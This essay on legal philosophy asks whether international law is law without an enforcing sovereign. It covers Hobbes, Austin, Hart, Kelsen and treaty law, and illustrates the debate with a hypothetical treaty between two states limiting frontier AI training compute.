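# Is international law really law without a sovereign to enforce it? The debate and its bearing on agreements to limit frontier AI

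## What the question asks, and what a treaty is

International law is the set of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It comes mainly from treaties, which are written agreements between states, and from custom. Within a country, a legislature makes the rules, courts apply them and police enforce the courts' decisions. States have no such institutions above them. Since Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, philosophers and lawyers have doubted whether rules without such institutions are really law, and they raise the doubt again whenever states want to rely on each other's promises about something dangerous.

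Suppose two rival states, A and B, host the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They agree that neither will let anyone on its territory train a model with more than a stated amount of computation. Two years later, B's intelligence service finds that A has secretly run a much larger training programme. B protests, and A replies that the limit never covered military laboratories. No court can hear the dispute, because neither state accepted any court's jurisdiction, and no police force can enter A's data centre and shut it down. B can complain, retaliate, or start its own large training programme. The question is whether A has broken the law or only a promise.

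### How a treaty comes to bind

A practising international lawyer would readily say that A has broken the law, provided the two states had made a treaty and it was in force. The rules for deciding this are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 2, a treaty is a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title. The parties must also have meant to create legal rights and duties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. Governments often choose the word "declaration" when they want only to announce aspirations, as they did at Rio in 1992, but some declarations are treaties, including the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong.

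Negotiators first agree on a text. They carry a document called "full powers" to show that their government sent them, though heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one. All the states that draw up the text must consent to it, but an international conference can adopt a text with the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting.

The states then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, as important treaties normally do, signing fixes the text and shows that a state intends to proceed, but does not yet bind the state to the terms. From then on, though, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. If A signed a limit on AI training and then began the largest training run in history while its parliament debated ratification, B would have a fair legal complaint even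 though the limit did not yet bind A.

Ratification is the act by which the state consents to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any legislation it needs. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or it is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A might try to exempt its military laboratories this way. If a treaty has few members and each joined on the understanding that the whole text would apply to all, such a reservation needs every party's acceptance, so B could block A's.

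The treaty enters into force on the terms its drafters chose. Many multilateral treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some require that these include particular kinds of state. The drafters of an AI limit would care about this, since a treaty without the leading AI states would not restrain the states that matter most. If the treaty does not set terms, it takes effect once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound.

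From then on, under Article 26, the treaty is "binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". A party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, so a statute from A's legislature licensing the big training run would not change A's obligations to B. A party may leave as the treaty provides or with everyone's consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A "fundamental change of circumstances" can also release a party, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent rested on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state that signed an AI treaty because it expected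 rapid technical progress would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen that progress.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A third state with its own data centres owes A and B nothing under their pact. Consent must also be at least minimally free, since Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter.

If A commits a material breach, meaning that it violates something essential to the treaty's purpose, Article 60 of the United Nations convention entitles B to suspend or end the treaty. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a type where one material breach radically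 changes every party's position. A limit on AI training looks like that type, because a single violator might get ahead of all the others.

B must ordinarily notify A and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If A objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach one within twelve months, either may start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General. Under the convention, either may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if it concerns peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart. The remedy the law gives B is permission to stop keeping its own side of the bargain. That may be enough for a trade concession, but if the treaty was meant to prevent a race, using the remedy means that the race resumes.

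### Custom

Article 26 can't be the source of the duty to keep treaties, because it is itself part of a treaty and binds states only if treaties are already binding. The usual explanation, which the United Nations Treaty Collection also gives, is that the duty comes from custom, because states had long treated the rules on treaties as binding before anyone wrote them down in 1969.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* describes customary international law as "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law". The conclusions, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), set two conditions, each of which must be proved separately. There must be a general practice, meaning one that is widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. States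 must also follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, known as *opinio juris*.

A sense of obligation separates custom from habit. If no state trained a model above a certain size for five years because chips were too scarce, every state's conduct would match a limit, but there would still be no rule. If states held back when they could have gone ahead, and told one another that the law required it, a rule might begin to form. A state that objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming would not be bound by it. A treaty's rule can also become custom and bind states that never joined the treaty, if their practice and sense of obligation come to match it.

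Establishing what custom requires is harder than the two conditions suggest. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) points out that there is little agreement on which acts of a state count as practice, or on how to weigh them. One of its examples is the *Paquete Habana*, a case decided by the US Supreme Court in 1900, which depended on whether custom forbade the capture of coastal fishing boats in wartime. Jurists from weaker maritime states believed that it did, while English jurists, whose country had the dominant navy, believed that it did not. A limit on AI training would almost certainly have to begin as a treaty, if only because there is no settled practice of restraint from which a custom could develop.

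### Four questions under one name

Someone who says the pact between A and B "isn't really law" might mean any of four things, and people arguing about international law often switch from one meaning to another without saying so.

The remark might mean that A's promise is not a legal rule at all. The definition in the United Nations convention helps lawyers tell treaties from political statements, but it assumes that international law exists, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that. John Bolton, later a US national security adviser, argued in 2000 that a domestic contract comes with a defined procedure for getting a remedy and a treaty does not, so there is "no reason to consider treaties as 'legally' binding internationally" (quoted in Hathaway and Shapiro, *Outcasting*, 2011).

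Or the speaker might accept that the promise is a rule but deny that it belongs to a legal system. Separate duties do not form a system if nothing settles how to make new ones, change old ones or judge disputes. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held roughly this view of international law. In *Doubts on Doubts* (2014), on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Bayram replies that international institutions have grown a great deal since Hart wrote.

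A different complaint is that the pact changes nothing. Compliance means behaviour that matches the rule, while effectiveness means behaviour that changed because of the rule. If A never had enough chips to exceed the limit, A complies perfectly but the treaty has had no effect on what it does. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made a general version of this complaint in a book reviewed by Guzman (2006). They argued that international law is a product of states pursuing their interests and does not lead states to comply against those interests. Guzman thought the claim defensible, if cruder than reality. But the claim is about what causes states to act as they do, so someone could accept it and still call the treaty law, just as a speed limit remains law on a road where everyone ignores it.

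Last, the speaker may think that A has no duty to obey. Suppose A and B had written the terms to keep every later member permanently behind them. The treaty could meet every formal requirement, yet the later members might owe it little loyalty. Conversely, an informal promise between two leaders could have no legal force and still be shameful to break.

### Why many lawyers call the question tired

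In March 2009 the American Society of International Law held its annual meeting in Washington under the title *International Law as Law* (2009). One plenary session was called "In What Sense is International Law Law?" The society's *ASIL Annual Meeting Program 2009* (2009) promised several perspectives on this familiar question, about which there was "no consensus".

According to Hathaway and Shapiro, most of the speakers began by expressing indignation that anyone had convened such a panel. Guzman, who moderated, thought the question "futile". Thomas Franck called it a "tired old question", and Alvarez (2009), in *But is it Law?*, was "appalled" to find colleagues still discussing a "1960's chestnut". They agreed that the better question was how well international law influences states.

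Their impatience is easy to understand. The classic argument against international law came from the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who held that law is the command of a sovereign, and most legal philosophers think Hart refuted him. The suspicion that the dispute is about a word is also old. Alvarez cites a 1945 article on "the controversy concerning the word 'law'". Correctly classifying the pact also doesn't help B work out whether A will cheat next year.

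Hathaway and Shapiro think the question still matters, and one of their reasons is moral. Legal systems can solve problems that no comparable institution can, so whether people should respect, support or obey international law depends partly on whether it is really law. They describe this value as a potential, which a bad legal system may fail to realise. This reason seems to me to matter rather little for an AI pact, because each party owes the others something on account of the promise and the shared danger, whatever the promise is called.

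Their other reason is stronger. Critics deny that international law is law chiefly because it cannot physically coerce anyone and so, they say, cannot affect behaviour as real law does. Answering them requires listing all the ways law can affect behaviour, which may reveal methods that work between states and that scholars had overlooked. Hathaway and Shapiro also argue that showing that international law matters in the way law must also shows that it matters. That conclusion is premature, because an institution may be able to influence states yet seldom do so, and only evidence about actual treaties can show how often it does. They do not claim to have settled whether international law is law, which they say would require a complete theory of law.

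Bayram, writing in Duck of Minerva, suggests that the label may also change how states bargain and make excuses, because once a norm becomes law they have to justify their conduct in legal terms. In the imagined case, A argues about what the clause covers instead of announcing that it has changed its mind about the limit. Bayram gives no measurements to support this view, but it would explain why governments argue over whether a commitment is legally binding.

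### Defects of kind and defects of degree

Critics of international law differ on how deficient it is. Goldsmith and Levinson report the harsher verdict, that it is "a qualitatively different and lesser species of law", if it is law at all. This is a defect in kind, meaning that international law lacks something that a thing must have to be law, or to be law in the full sense. A debating society that hands down verdicts has this kind of defect, because recruiting more members would not make it a court. The milder verdict is a defect in degree, like that of a court with a four-year backlog. International law would then have what law needs but have less of it, and would sit low on a scale that also includes domestic law, with its own vague statutes and unpunished crimes.

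Whether the defect is one of kind or of degree matters to B in practice. If it is one of kind, only a power above both states can turn the pact into law, and B should read the pact as a statement of A's present intentions. If it is one of degree, tighter definitions, better inspection and more serious consequences for cheating would each help.

One way to test whether law needs a sovereign to enforce it is to look at something people already call law that also lacks one. Goldsmith and Levinson propose constitutional law, which, like international law, binds the state itself and has no higher power to enforce it. The comparison is a problem for anyone who accepts constitutions as law but not treaties. It does not by itself show that either is law, and Austin consistently excluded both. Goldsmith and Levinson do not take sides on that question, but say that if the doubts about international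 law are good ones, they apply to constitutional law too. The lack of a sovereign may even be an advantage. Waldron (2021), in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of International Rule of Law*, raises the possibility that the rule of law is easier to achieve between states, because Hobbes's problem of how to subject a sovereign to his own law does not arise there.

Skeptics make three charges against agreements like the one between A and B. The first is that they are unenforceable, because no power above the states can compel a strong one to comply. The second is that their terms are indeterminate, because no legislature or court has final authority to decide, say, whether a military laboratory falls under the limit. The third is that their legitimacy is weak, because they are meant to bind self-governing peoples to rules that foreigners helped to write. Each of these might be a defect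 in kind or only in degree, and the answer may not be the same for all three.

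## The case that law needs a sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined two people who make a bargain with no government over them, and one of them has to perform first. After he does, the other has what he wanted and gains nothing by keeping his side. The first person can foresee this, so he would be a fool to start. Raponi, in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?*, quotes Hobbes's explanation that "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition, avarice, anger" unless people fear some power that can coerce them.

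The threat of punishment gives the second man a reason to perform, and the first, knowing this, can safely go ahead. Hobbes held that nobody can have an obligation to act against his own interests. So on Raponi's reading, the man who must go first has no obligation at all without the threat, which therefore does more than enforce existing obligations.

Hobbes also wanted a sovereign to settle disagreements, because honest people differ about what is right and about what they agreed to. Someone must say what the rules are, apply them to the case and carry out the decision. The sovereign's decision has to be final, because if another body could overrule it, the dispute would start again there. For the same reason, Hobbes allowed no right to rebel.

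A and B are in much the same position as the two men. If A stops its big training programme because B has promised to do the same, and B secretly continues, A loses time it can't recover by protesting. Hobbes thought that kings face one another as individuals would without a government, but he never proposed a sovereign over them. He remarked that hostile kings still protect the work of their own subjects, so their standoff causes less misery than a war between individuals would. Under his argument, A could go first without an enforcer if it had some other good reason to expect B to keep its promise.

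### Austin's definition of law

Nearly two centuries later John Austin made the threat of harm part of the definition of law. Austin, an English barrister with few cases, gave up practice in 1825 and soon afterwards took the first chair of jurisprudence at the new University of London. His lectures drew a small, shrinking audience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*. He published the lectures in 1832.

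Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined*, starts by defining a command as a wish that one party expresses to another when the first is able and willing to harm the second for ignoring it. The tone makes no difference. If soldiers send their general a polite petition that he dare not refuse, they have commanded him. A demand that nobody can or will enforce is not a command, however forcefully it is worded.

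Austin calls the threatened harm a sanction. For him, having a duty means being exposed to a sanction, so every duty requires a command and every command requires a sanction. Rewards don't count, because offering payment persuades people without obliging them. A command becomes a law when it covers a whole class of acts. A government's order to stop the grain ships now in harbour is a particular command, while a ban on exporting grain is a law.

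Austin distinguishes the law of the land, which he calls positive law, from other rules, such as those parents set for children and masters set for servants. Positive law comes from a sovereign, a person or body that most of the society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one else. Hathaway and Shapiro give his British example, the King-in-Parliament. Austin adds in his preface that the sovereign must set the law for members of the society in which it is supreme.

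International custom fails this test at the first step because it grows out of the opinion of nations in general, and Austin thought such an indefinite body could not form or announce a wish. A treaty avoids this problem because it has definite authors, but A and B are equals making promises, and neither is the other's subject. If B grew strong enough to order A to shut down its data centre and punish A for refusing, its order would be a real command under Austin's definitions. It still would not be positive law, because A's people do not belong to the society that B rules.

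Austin called rules of this sort positive morality. They are morality because no sovereign set them to its subjects, and positive because they come from human beings, whether or not they are any good. He didn't mean the label as an insult. "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another," he wrote, a sentence that became a motto of legal positivism, the view that what counts as law depends on social facts, not moral merit. He admired the German jurist von Martens for collecting the rules that nations actually followed, and regretted only that von Martens had not called them "positive international morality".

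Austin also thought these rules had some force, because states that break them risk "provoking general hostility". He set a low threshold for a sanction, since "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" was enough, and Hathaway and Shapiro point out that he never explicitly required it to be physical. His objection to international law was that nobody with authority over states issued it, which stiffer penalties would not change.

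For the same reason, Austin denied that constitutional rules binding the sovereign are law. In his view, a Parliament that violated the British constitution might provoke a revolt, but it would not be breaking the law. A sovereign obeys no one, so no one else can command it, and it cannot command itself. Austin says a law that a man sets to himself is a law only metaphorically, because whether he suffers the penalty depends on his own will. Rules about what the sovereign may not do therefore rest on opinion, as the rules between states do, and Goldsmith and Levinson note that he classed both as positive morality.

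### What Hart refuted

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart attacked nearly every part of this definition. His best-known example is a gunman who demands a victim's money or his life. On Austin's account, a legal system is the same situation on a larger scale, with a population that habitually obeys. The victim had to hand over the money, but nobody would say he had a duty to. Hart concluded that a threat cannot create an obligation. People treat a valid legal rule as a standard for conduct and cite it to justify punishment.

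This refutes the argument that A has no obligation because nobody will punish it, but it does not show that a legal system could do without punishment altogether. As Raponi says, Hart proves only that sanctions are not sufficient for law, and someone can agree with Hart and still think sanctions are necessary.

Many laws carry no penalty. The rules about wills tell people how to leave their property if they want to, and a man who forgets the witnesses hasn't disobeyed anyone, but his will has no effect. Austin argued that every law conferring a right also puts a duty on someone else, as a valid will does on the executor, but the man who forgot the witnesses still faces no penalty. The rules on signing and ratifying treaties are of the same kind, so their lack of a penalty is not a defect. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that law needs enforcement, because an heir whose inheritance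 is seized can get a court to send bailiffs.

Hart's argument about succession is a stronger objection. When a king dies and his son takes over, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying the son, but his first statute is still law. The dead king's statutes also stay in force. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, two centuries after the Parliament that passed it had dissolved. Habits of obedience can't explain either fact, but both follow from a rule about who may legislate, which officials accept although no sovereign commanded it. A critic who rejects international law because it has no sovereign at its foundation is therefore asking for something that English law also lacks. This argument doesn't show that states accept a comparable rule, and Hart had doubts that they do.

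Parliament also makes laws that apply to its own members, which is odd if laws are commands, since nobody can command himself. Austin anticipated this objection and wrote that a member of the assembly is the judge's superior as a legislator and the judge's inferior as a citizen. Hart replied that nobody can separate those two roles without rules that determine when the members are acting as a legislature. His argument bears directly on treaties, because it shows that there is nothing odd about states making the rules that bind them.

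Many countries have no sovereign of Austin's kind. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of the United States, whose Constitution is very hard to amend and forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Even the people as a whole therefore lack unlimited power. Custom is also a problem for Austin's theory, because domestic courts recognise it as a source of law. He thought a custom becomes law only when judges apply it with the sovereign's backing, but judges often apply a custom because they believe it is already law.

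After Hart, nobody can dismiss international law merely because it has no commander or because much of it is custom. But B still has no way to get A's data centre closed, and that objection never really depended on Austin's theory. Hathaway and Shapiro cite the jurist Edward Jenks, who in 1933 denied both that all laws are commands and that they need an omnipotent sovereign. Jenks still thought international law was not fully law, because its tribunals "cannot enforce submission to their decisions".

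### The objection repaired

Hathaway and Shapiro defend international law, but they first rebuild the sceptic's case to avoid Hart's criticisms. They suggest that Austin's core idea was that law tries to affect behaviour through penalties that officials impose on people who disobey. A sceptic can keep that idea without the command or the sovereign, and still has two objections to treating international law as law.

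One, which they call the Internality Objection, is that a legal system must enforce its rules through its own officials. Their example is the World Trade Organization. When they wrote in 2011, it was one of the strongest international institutions, with a compulsory system for judging disputes and 153 members that accounted for more than 97 percent of world trade. Yet if a member ignored a ruling, the organisation could only authorise the injured state to raise tariffs in return, and that state's own officials had to do the enforcing.

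The Brute Force Objection concerns the means of enforcement. On this view, real law ultimately relies on physical force, and a tariff is not physical force. As Judith Hippler Bello wrote in 1996, "The WTO has no jailhouse, no bail bondsmen, no blue helmets." A regime can face one of the two objections without the other. It might have its own officials but let them do nothing worse than suspend a member's vote, or it might rely on violence but leave it to private citizens.

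Critics usually make both objections together. Hathaway and Shapiro call the combination the Modern State Conception of law because it is modeled on a state with a monopoly of force. They explain it with a parking ticket. The rule that drivers must feed the meter is a conduct rule. The rule that a driver who breaks it must pay a fine is a primary enforcement rule, because the offender himself must follow it. If he doesn't pay, secondary enforcement rules require or allow others to act against him. For example, his employer may have to withhold part of his wages, or the police may seize his car. If the employer refuses, a further rule may apply to the employer. Together these rules form an enforcement chain, which eventually leads to an official using force.

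In these terms, the conception is that most legal rules of conduct must be part of law enforcement chains. A chain counts as a law enforcement chain only if some secondary link requires or permits officials to use physical force on the violator or his property. A regime with police but no prisons could meet this standard. The conception also leaves open why people obey. The international lawyer Anthony D'Amato argued that enforcement can't be the hallmark of law, since people mostly obey the law because they believe it is right. A sceptic can agree about their motives and still insist that law must be backed by physical force.

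The chain for the pact between A and B is short. The conduct rule limits training, and if A violates it, B may stop complying after the notice and waiting periods. The pact has no provision for sending an official to A's data centre. The UN Security Council might declare the violation a threat to peace and authorise force, but the soldiers would belong to member states, not the UN.

The founders of the United Nations had planned something closer to the sceptic's model. States would sign special agreements to make troops available to the Security Council, and a Military Staff Committee would direct them. The Cold War ended the plan and no state signed such an agreement, so national armies fought in Korea and in the first Gulf War with the Council's approval. NATO has a governing council and a response force, but Hathaway and Shapiro think it still falls short of the model because the ban on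 aggression it enforces belongs to the UN Charter rather than to NATO. A plainer reason is that NATO exists to fight attackers, not to discipline members that break its own treaty.

Hart's arguments do not refute the Modern State Conception. Its defenders can accept that law may come from custom or from a legislature that binds its own members, and that a new king's first statute is law on the day he makes it. Rules about wills are not counterexamples, because the conception covers only rules of conduct and holds that most of those, not all, need enforcement. Defenders can even grant that Hart's gunman creates no obligation, because they claim that force is necessary for law, not that it is sufficient.

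Refuting him requires showing either that law can exist without enforcement or that enforcement can take another form. Joseph Raz tried to show the first by imagining a society of angels who always do what they think right. They would still disagree and sometimes injure one another by accident, so they would need a legislature to set general rules and judges to settle disputes, but they wouldn't need police. Many people feel that such a society has law. Hathaway and Shapiro share that intuition, but they don't rely on the example because others have the opposite reaction.

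Frederick Schauer and Ekow Yankah object to the method itself. According to Raponi, they think that a theory of law should illuminate law as people experience it, and that coercion is central to that experience. She replies that a theorist who works only from the dominant features of existing domestic systems may have prejudged whether anything else counts as law. Her reply is fair, but it does little to help defenders of treaties. Raz himself concluded that a legal system without sanctions is logically possible but humanly impossible, and a sceptic about states hardly needs more than that. Hathaway and Shapiro instead argue that enforcement can consist of excluding violators from benefits.

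### Law that nobody need care about

A sceptic can also grant that the pact is law but argue that law of this kind isn't worth much to B. Hathaway and Shapiro expect this argument. They say that someone who can no longer deny that systems without their own police are legal systems may still call them deficient. D'Amato, who disagrees with the sceptics, put their practical question well when he asked how anyone enforces a rule against an entire nation, especially a superpower.

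This version owes more to Hobbes than to Austin, because it treats assurance as what people want from law. Citizens may obey out of conscience only because they trust the state to punish those who don't. Hathaway and Shapiro make this point themselves, against D'Amato, and say people want to know they won't be "suckers". A state that holds back its most advanced AI programme while a rival might be cheating has the same worry on a larger scale. If the pact can't relieve that worry, B gains little from learning that the pact is law.

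The argument also has a moral side. Officials are a small minority of any population, but because they are organised, they can compel nearly anyone, and a sceptic may think law deserves respect because of this power. Hathaway and Shapiro value law for the problems it can solve. They agree that a legal system must ensure that people meet its demands, but they regard force as only one way of doing so.

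The functional argument depends on a factual claim, that rules without central force seldom change what strong states do, and not on how philosophers define law. Realists, a school of international relations theorists, hold that states keep treaties only when it suits them. Raponi notes that they go further than sceptics of Austin's type, who can still say that a state has a moral duty to keep its word. Realists need evidence about how states behave, because the absence of a world police force does not by itself support their claim.

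Austin himself gave a reason not to assume that a rule is weak because it has no enforcer. Duelling was illegal in most of Europe, and Christianity condemned it, but a gentleman who declined a challenge faced such contempt that he might feel forced to fight. The code of honour had no police, yet it could defeat a law backed by courts and prisons. Austin also quotes John Locke, who thought that scarcely one man in ten thousand could bear the constant dislike of his own club. States may be less sensitive to contempt than gentlemen were, and a state that sees a decisive military advantage within reach may not much mind being disliked.

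Sceptics also benefit from what Hathaway and Shapiro describe as a trap for defenders of international law. To answer the charge that it is weak, defenders are tempted to point to institutions with real force, such as the United Nations as its founders planned it. Critics can then reply that such an institution would rule nations as a state rules its citizens, which is especially hard to defend when the nation is a democracy. International law therefore looks either too weak to be law or too strong for a free people to accept. The dilemma assumes that rules can be enforced only if a central body applies force, and Hathaway and Shapiro mainly reply by disputing that assumption.

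## Hart and Kelsen on law without a world state

H.L.A. Hart and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen both rejected Austin's claim that law requires a sovereign. They agreed that international rules are law even though no central institutions make, apply and enforce them for everyone. Kelsen thought the rules formed an early type of legal system, while Hart thought they were a collection of separate rules because he could find no further rule that tied them together.

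### Primary and secondary rules

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart imagines a society with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members accept rules against violence, theft and deception and press one another to follow them. Hart calls these primary rules because they tell people what they must or must not do.

For Hart, people accept a rule when they treat it as a standard of conduct, an attitude he calls the internal point of view. An outside observer could learn that cars usually stop at red lights, but drivers also treat a red light as a reason to stop. An accepted rule imposes an obligation once the pressure to conform is serious, even if that pressure is only disapproval and shame.

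Hart expects primary rules alone to work only in a small community with close ties and stable surroundings. Elsewhere, people who disagree about what the rules are have no text or official to consult, a defect he calls uncertainty. The rules are also static, because nobody can deliberately make or repeal one, and habits become duties or fade away only slowly. In an extreme case, a creditor could not release a debtor.

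The remaining defect is inefficiency. Nobody has authority to decide whether someone broke a rule, so disputes drag on, and victims who punish offenders themselves may start vendettas. Hart thought the lack of a judge was much more serious than the lack of official punishment, and noted that many societies had judges long before they had official punishment.

Secondary rules, which are rules about rules, cure all three defects. A rule of recognition determines which rules count as the society's law. It might be that the rules listed on a public monument are law, or that whatever Parliament enacts is law and overrides custom. Rules of change give someone the power to make and repeal rules. They also let private people make contracts and wills, which Hart, following Kelsen, compared to legislating on a small scale. Rules of adjudication determine who may decide whether someone has broken a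 rule, and set the procedure for deciding.

Hart called the combination of primary and secondary rules the heart of a legal system. He did not offer it as a definition of law, so he still had to decide whether to call the rules between states law when they seemed to lack secondary rules.

### Why states need neither a sovereign nor a police force

Hart took up that question in chapter X, the last of his book. The absence of central sanctions did not trouble him much, since he had already argued that having a duty is different from being likely to suffer for ignoring it. But his own book contained a better objection. He had written that a domestic legal system must have organised force, because people are roughly equal in strength and often tempted to cheat, and without it those who obey willingly would be at the mercy of those who don't. If force is necessary within a country for these reasons,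 it would seem to be necessary between countries too. Bisogni (2021), in *The Question To Be Faced Is One of Fact*, thinks this is why Hart needed a whole chapter on international law.

Hart replied that states are in a different position from individuals. One state cannot attack another unnoticed, other states may join in, and even the strongest cannot be confident how a war will end. States therefore have reasons to hold back that a burglar lacks. States are also very unequal in strength, so a threat of punishment might fail to deter the most powerful, and carrying it out could be dangerous for everyone else.

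The argument works for open war, but B can rely on it much less for a limit on AI training. A can run its programme in secret and hope to profit before anyone finds out, so its position is more like the burglar's. Hart showed at most that some important rules between states can work without a police force.

Hart also held that a state is sovereign to the extent that international law leaves it free, so a state can be sovereign and still have legal limits. Some theorists had tried to reconcile sovereignty with obligation by saying that states are bound only by limits they impose on themselves. Hart answered that the duty to keep promises cannot itself come from a promise, and that some duties arise without any promise. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, gives two of Hart's examples: a newly independent state immediately has the general obligations of international law, and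 a landlocked state that acquires a coast becomes subject to the rules on territorial waters.

Hart also rejected Austin's classification of international law as "positive morality". Governments in a legal dispute cite treaties, precedents and the writings of jurists, often without mentioning right and wrong. Many rules of international law are also morally indifferent. States need to agree on a width for territorial waters, but nobody has to think the chosen width is morally better than a slightly different one. A compute threshold, such as the limit in the pact between A and B, is the same sort of rule. States can also agree to change such rules on a chosen date, which is impossible with moral rules.

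### A set of rules, not a system

Hart defended international law as law but denied that it was a legal system. He thought it resembled domestic law in function and content, but its form was closer to that of a society with only primary rules. States usually obeyed the judgments of the International Court of Justice, but none had to accept its jurisdiction. The United Nations could not reliably enforce the law either, because a veto could paralyse the Security Council.

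Hart considered two candidates for international law's rule of recognition. He found the first, "agreements must be kept", too narrow because not every international duty comes from an agreement. The second, from Kelsen, was that states should behave as they have customarily behaved. Hart called this a "useless reduplication" because it adds nothing to the fact that states accept certain rules as binding.

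Because international law has no rule of recognition, Hart thought, one has to wait and see whether states accept a new rule. A British lawyer, by contrast, can say before Parliament votes that a bill will be law if it passes. He concluded that international rules form "not a system but a set". But he regarded a rule of recognition as a luxury, and thought each rule could bind on its own if states treated it as a standard and put pressure on those that broke it.

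Hart thought international law lacked a real test of validity but would gain one if states generally recognised that treaties among many states could bind those that had not joined. Such treaties would then be legislation.

### Testing the verdict on treaties and state responsibility

Hart's chapter on international law has had few admirers. Waldron (2013), in *International Law*, accepts what Hart wrote about sovereignty and sanctions but finds the rest obtuse, and calls Hart's remarks on the absence of secondary rules "quite unjustified". The simplest way to check that criticism is to sort some actual rules of international law into primary and secondary ones.

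The law of treaties would govern how A and B sign, ratify, suspend and leave their pact. The law of state responsibility covers what follows when a state breaks an international obligation of any kind. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. It calls them all secondary rules, meaning only that they operate after a state has broken some other rule. Hart's use of the term is narrower in one respect, because he counts a rule that simply imposes a duty as primary.

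| Rule | What it does for A and B | Kind of rule in Hart's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty in force binds its parties | Marks the limit on training as law | Recognition |
| A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm | Ranks a few rules above anything A and B agree | Recognition |
| Signature, ratification, reservation and withdrawal | Let A and B create, adjust and end their own duties | Change, for consenting states only |
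| Suspension after a material breach | Lets B stop keeping its side | Change |
| Notice, objection and conciliation | Slow the dispute down, but conciliators cannot impose an answer | At most the start of adjudication |
| Attribution of conduct to a state | Settles whether a company's training run counts as A's act | Secondary, but none of the three types |
| Duty to stop and make reparation | Requires A to end the run and repair the harm | Primary |
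| Limits on what an injured state may do in return | Restrict B's retaliation | Secondary, limiting penalties |

Some of these classifications are debatable. "A treaty in force binds its parties" sounds like a duty to keep one's word, but lawyers also use it to distinguish legal commitments from governments' other promises. Rules on attribution fit Hart's broad description of secondary rules, which includes rules that control how primary rules operate, but they do not identify law, change it or appoint a judge.

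However one settles the doubtful cases, states clearly have rules of change, because they could not make treaties without them, just as companies could not make contracts. By Hart's own comparison, A and B exercise a small legislative power when they ratify. If he meant that international law has no secondary rules at all, he was wrong, because the rules on making treaties were already customary law when he wrote. But the table contains no rule of adjudication that gives anyone general authority to decide whether A broke the limit.

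### What Hart may have meant

Lefkowitz (2017), in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, argues that Hart did not make the crude mistake his critics attribute to him. In the passage they attack, Hart wrote that international law lacks the secondary rules "which provide for legislature and courts". A rule that lets two parties bind themselves provides for neither a legislature nor courts. It resembles contract law, whereas a legislature makes rules for people who have not agreed to them.

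On this reading, a simple society has no division of labour. In a modern state, officials make, identify and apply the law, and ordinary people need only obey it. In a simple society everyone shares these tasks, so the rules exist only if most members accept them from the internal point of view. Lefkowitz's slides for *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?* describe a legal system in this sense as a hierarchy of rulers and ruled. Few of Hart's critics would deny that states mostly have no rulers above them.

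Hart introduced secondary rules as cures for uncertainty, rigidity and inefficiency. In *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, Payandeh (2010) argues that if international arrangements cure the same defects, it should not matter that they don't resemble a parliament or a national court.

Payandeh finds several that partly serve this purpose. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered all UN members to take measures against terrorism, and in 2004 it ordered them to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Member states had agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, but they did not each consent to these new duties. Payandeh regards the orders as legislation in Hart's sense. They also count against the claim that states have no rulers at all. However, any permanent member can veto an order, so the Council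 can legislate for those members only with their permission.

In *International Law*, an EJIL: Talk! blog post on whether international law is a system or a set, Ahmad Haque offers a different objection to Lefkowitz. If every state accepted that a treaty binds them all once two-thirds of them ratify it, there would be general legislation without a standing legislature or a separate class of officials. Yet Hart said international law would acquire a test of validity in a case close to this one. Haque infers that Hart was looking for a shared rule of recognition, with or without specialised institutions.

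Lefkowitz explains Hart's remarks about courts and legislatures well, but Haque better explains what Hart said would change his mind. The historical question matters less to B than Payandeh's does. B wants to know whether any institution can settle what the limit means and whether A broke it, and would not care if that institution looked nothing like a domestic court.

### Is there a rule of recognition after all?

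Lawyers usually cite Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice for the sources of international law. Under this article, which Green (2022) quotes in *The Precarious Rationality of International Law*, the court must apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. Judicial decisions and the writings of leading jurists are only aids to determining what the law is.

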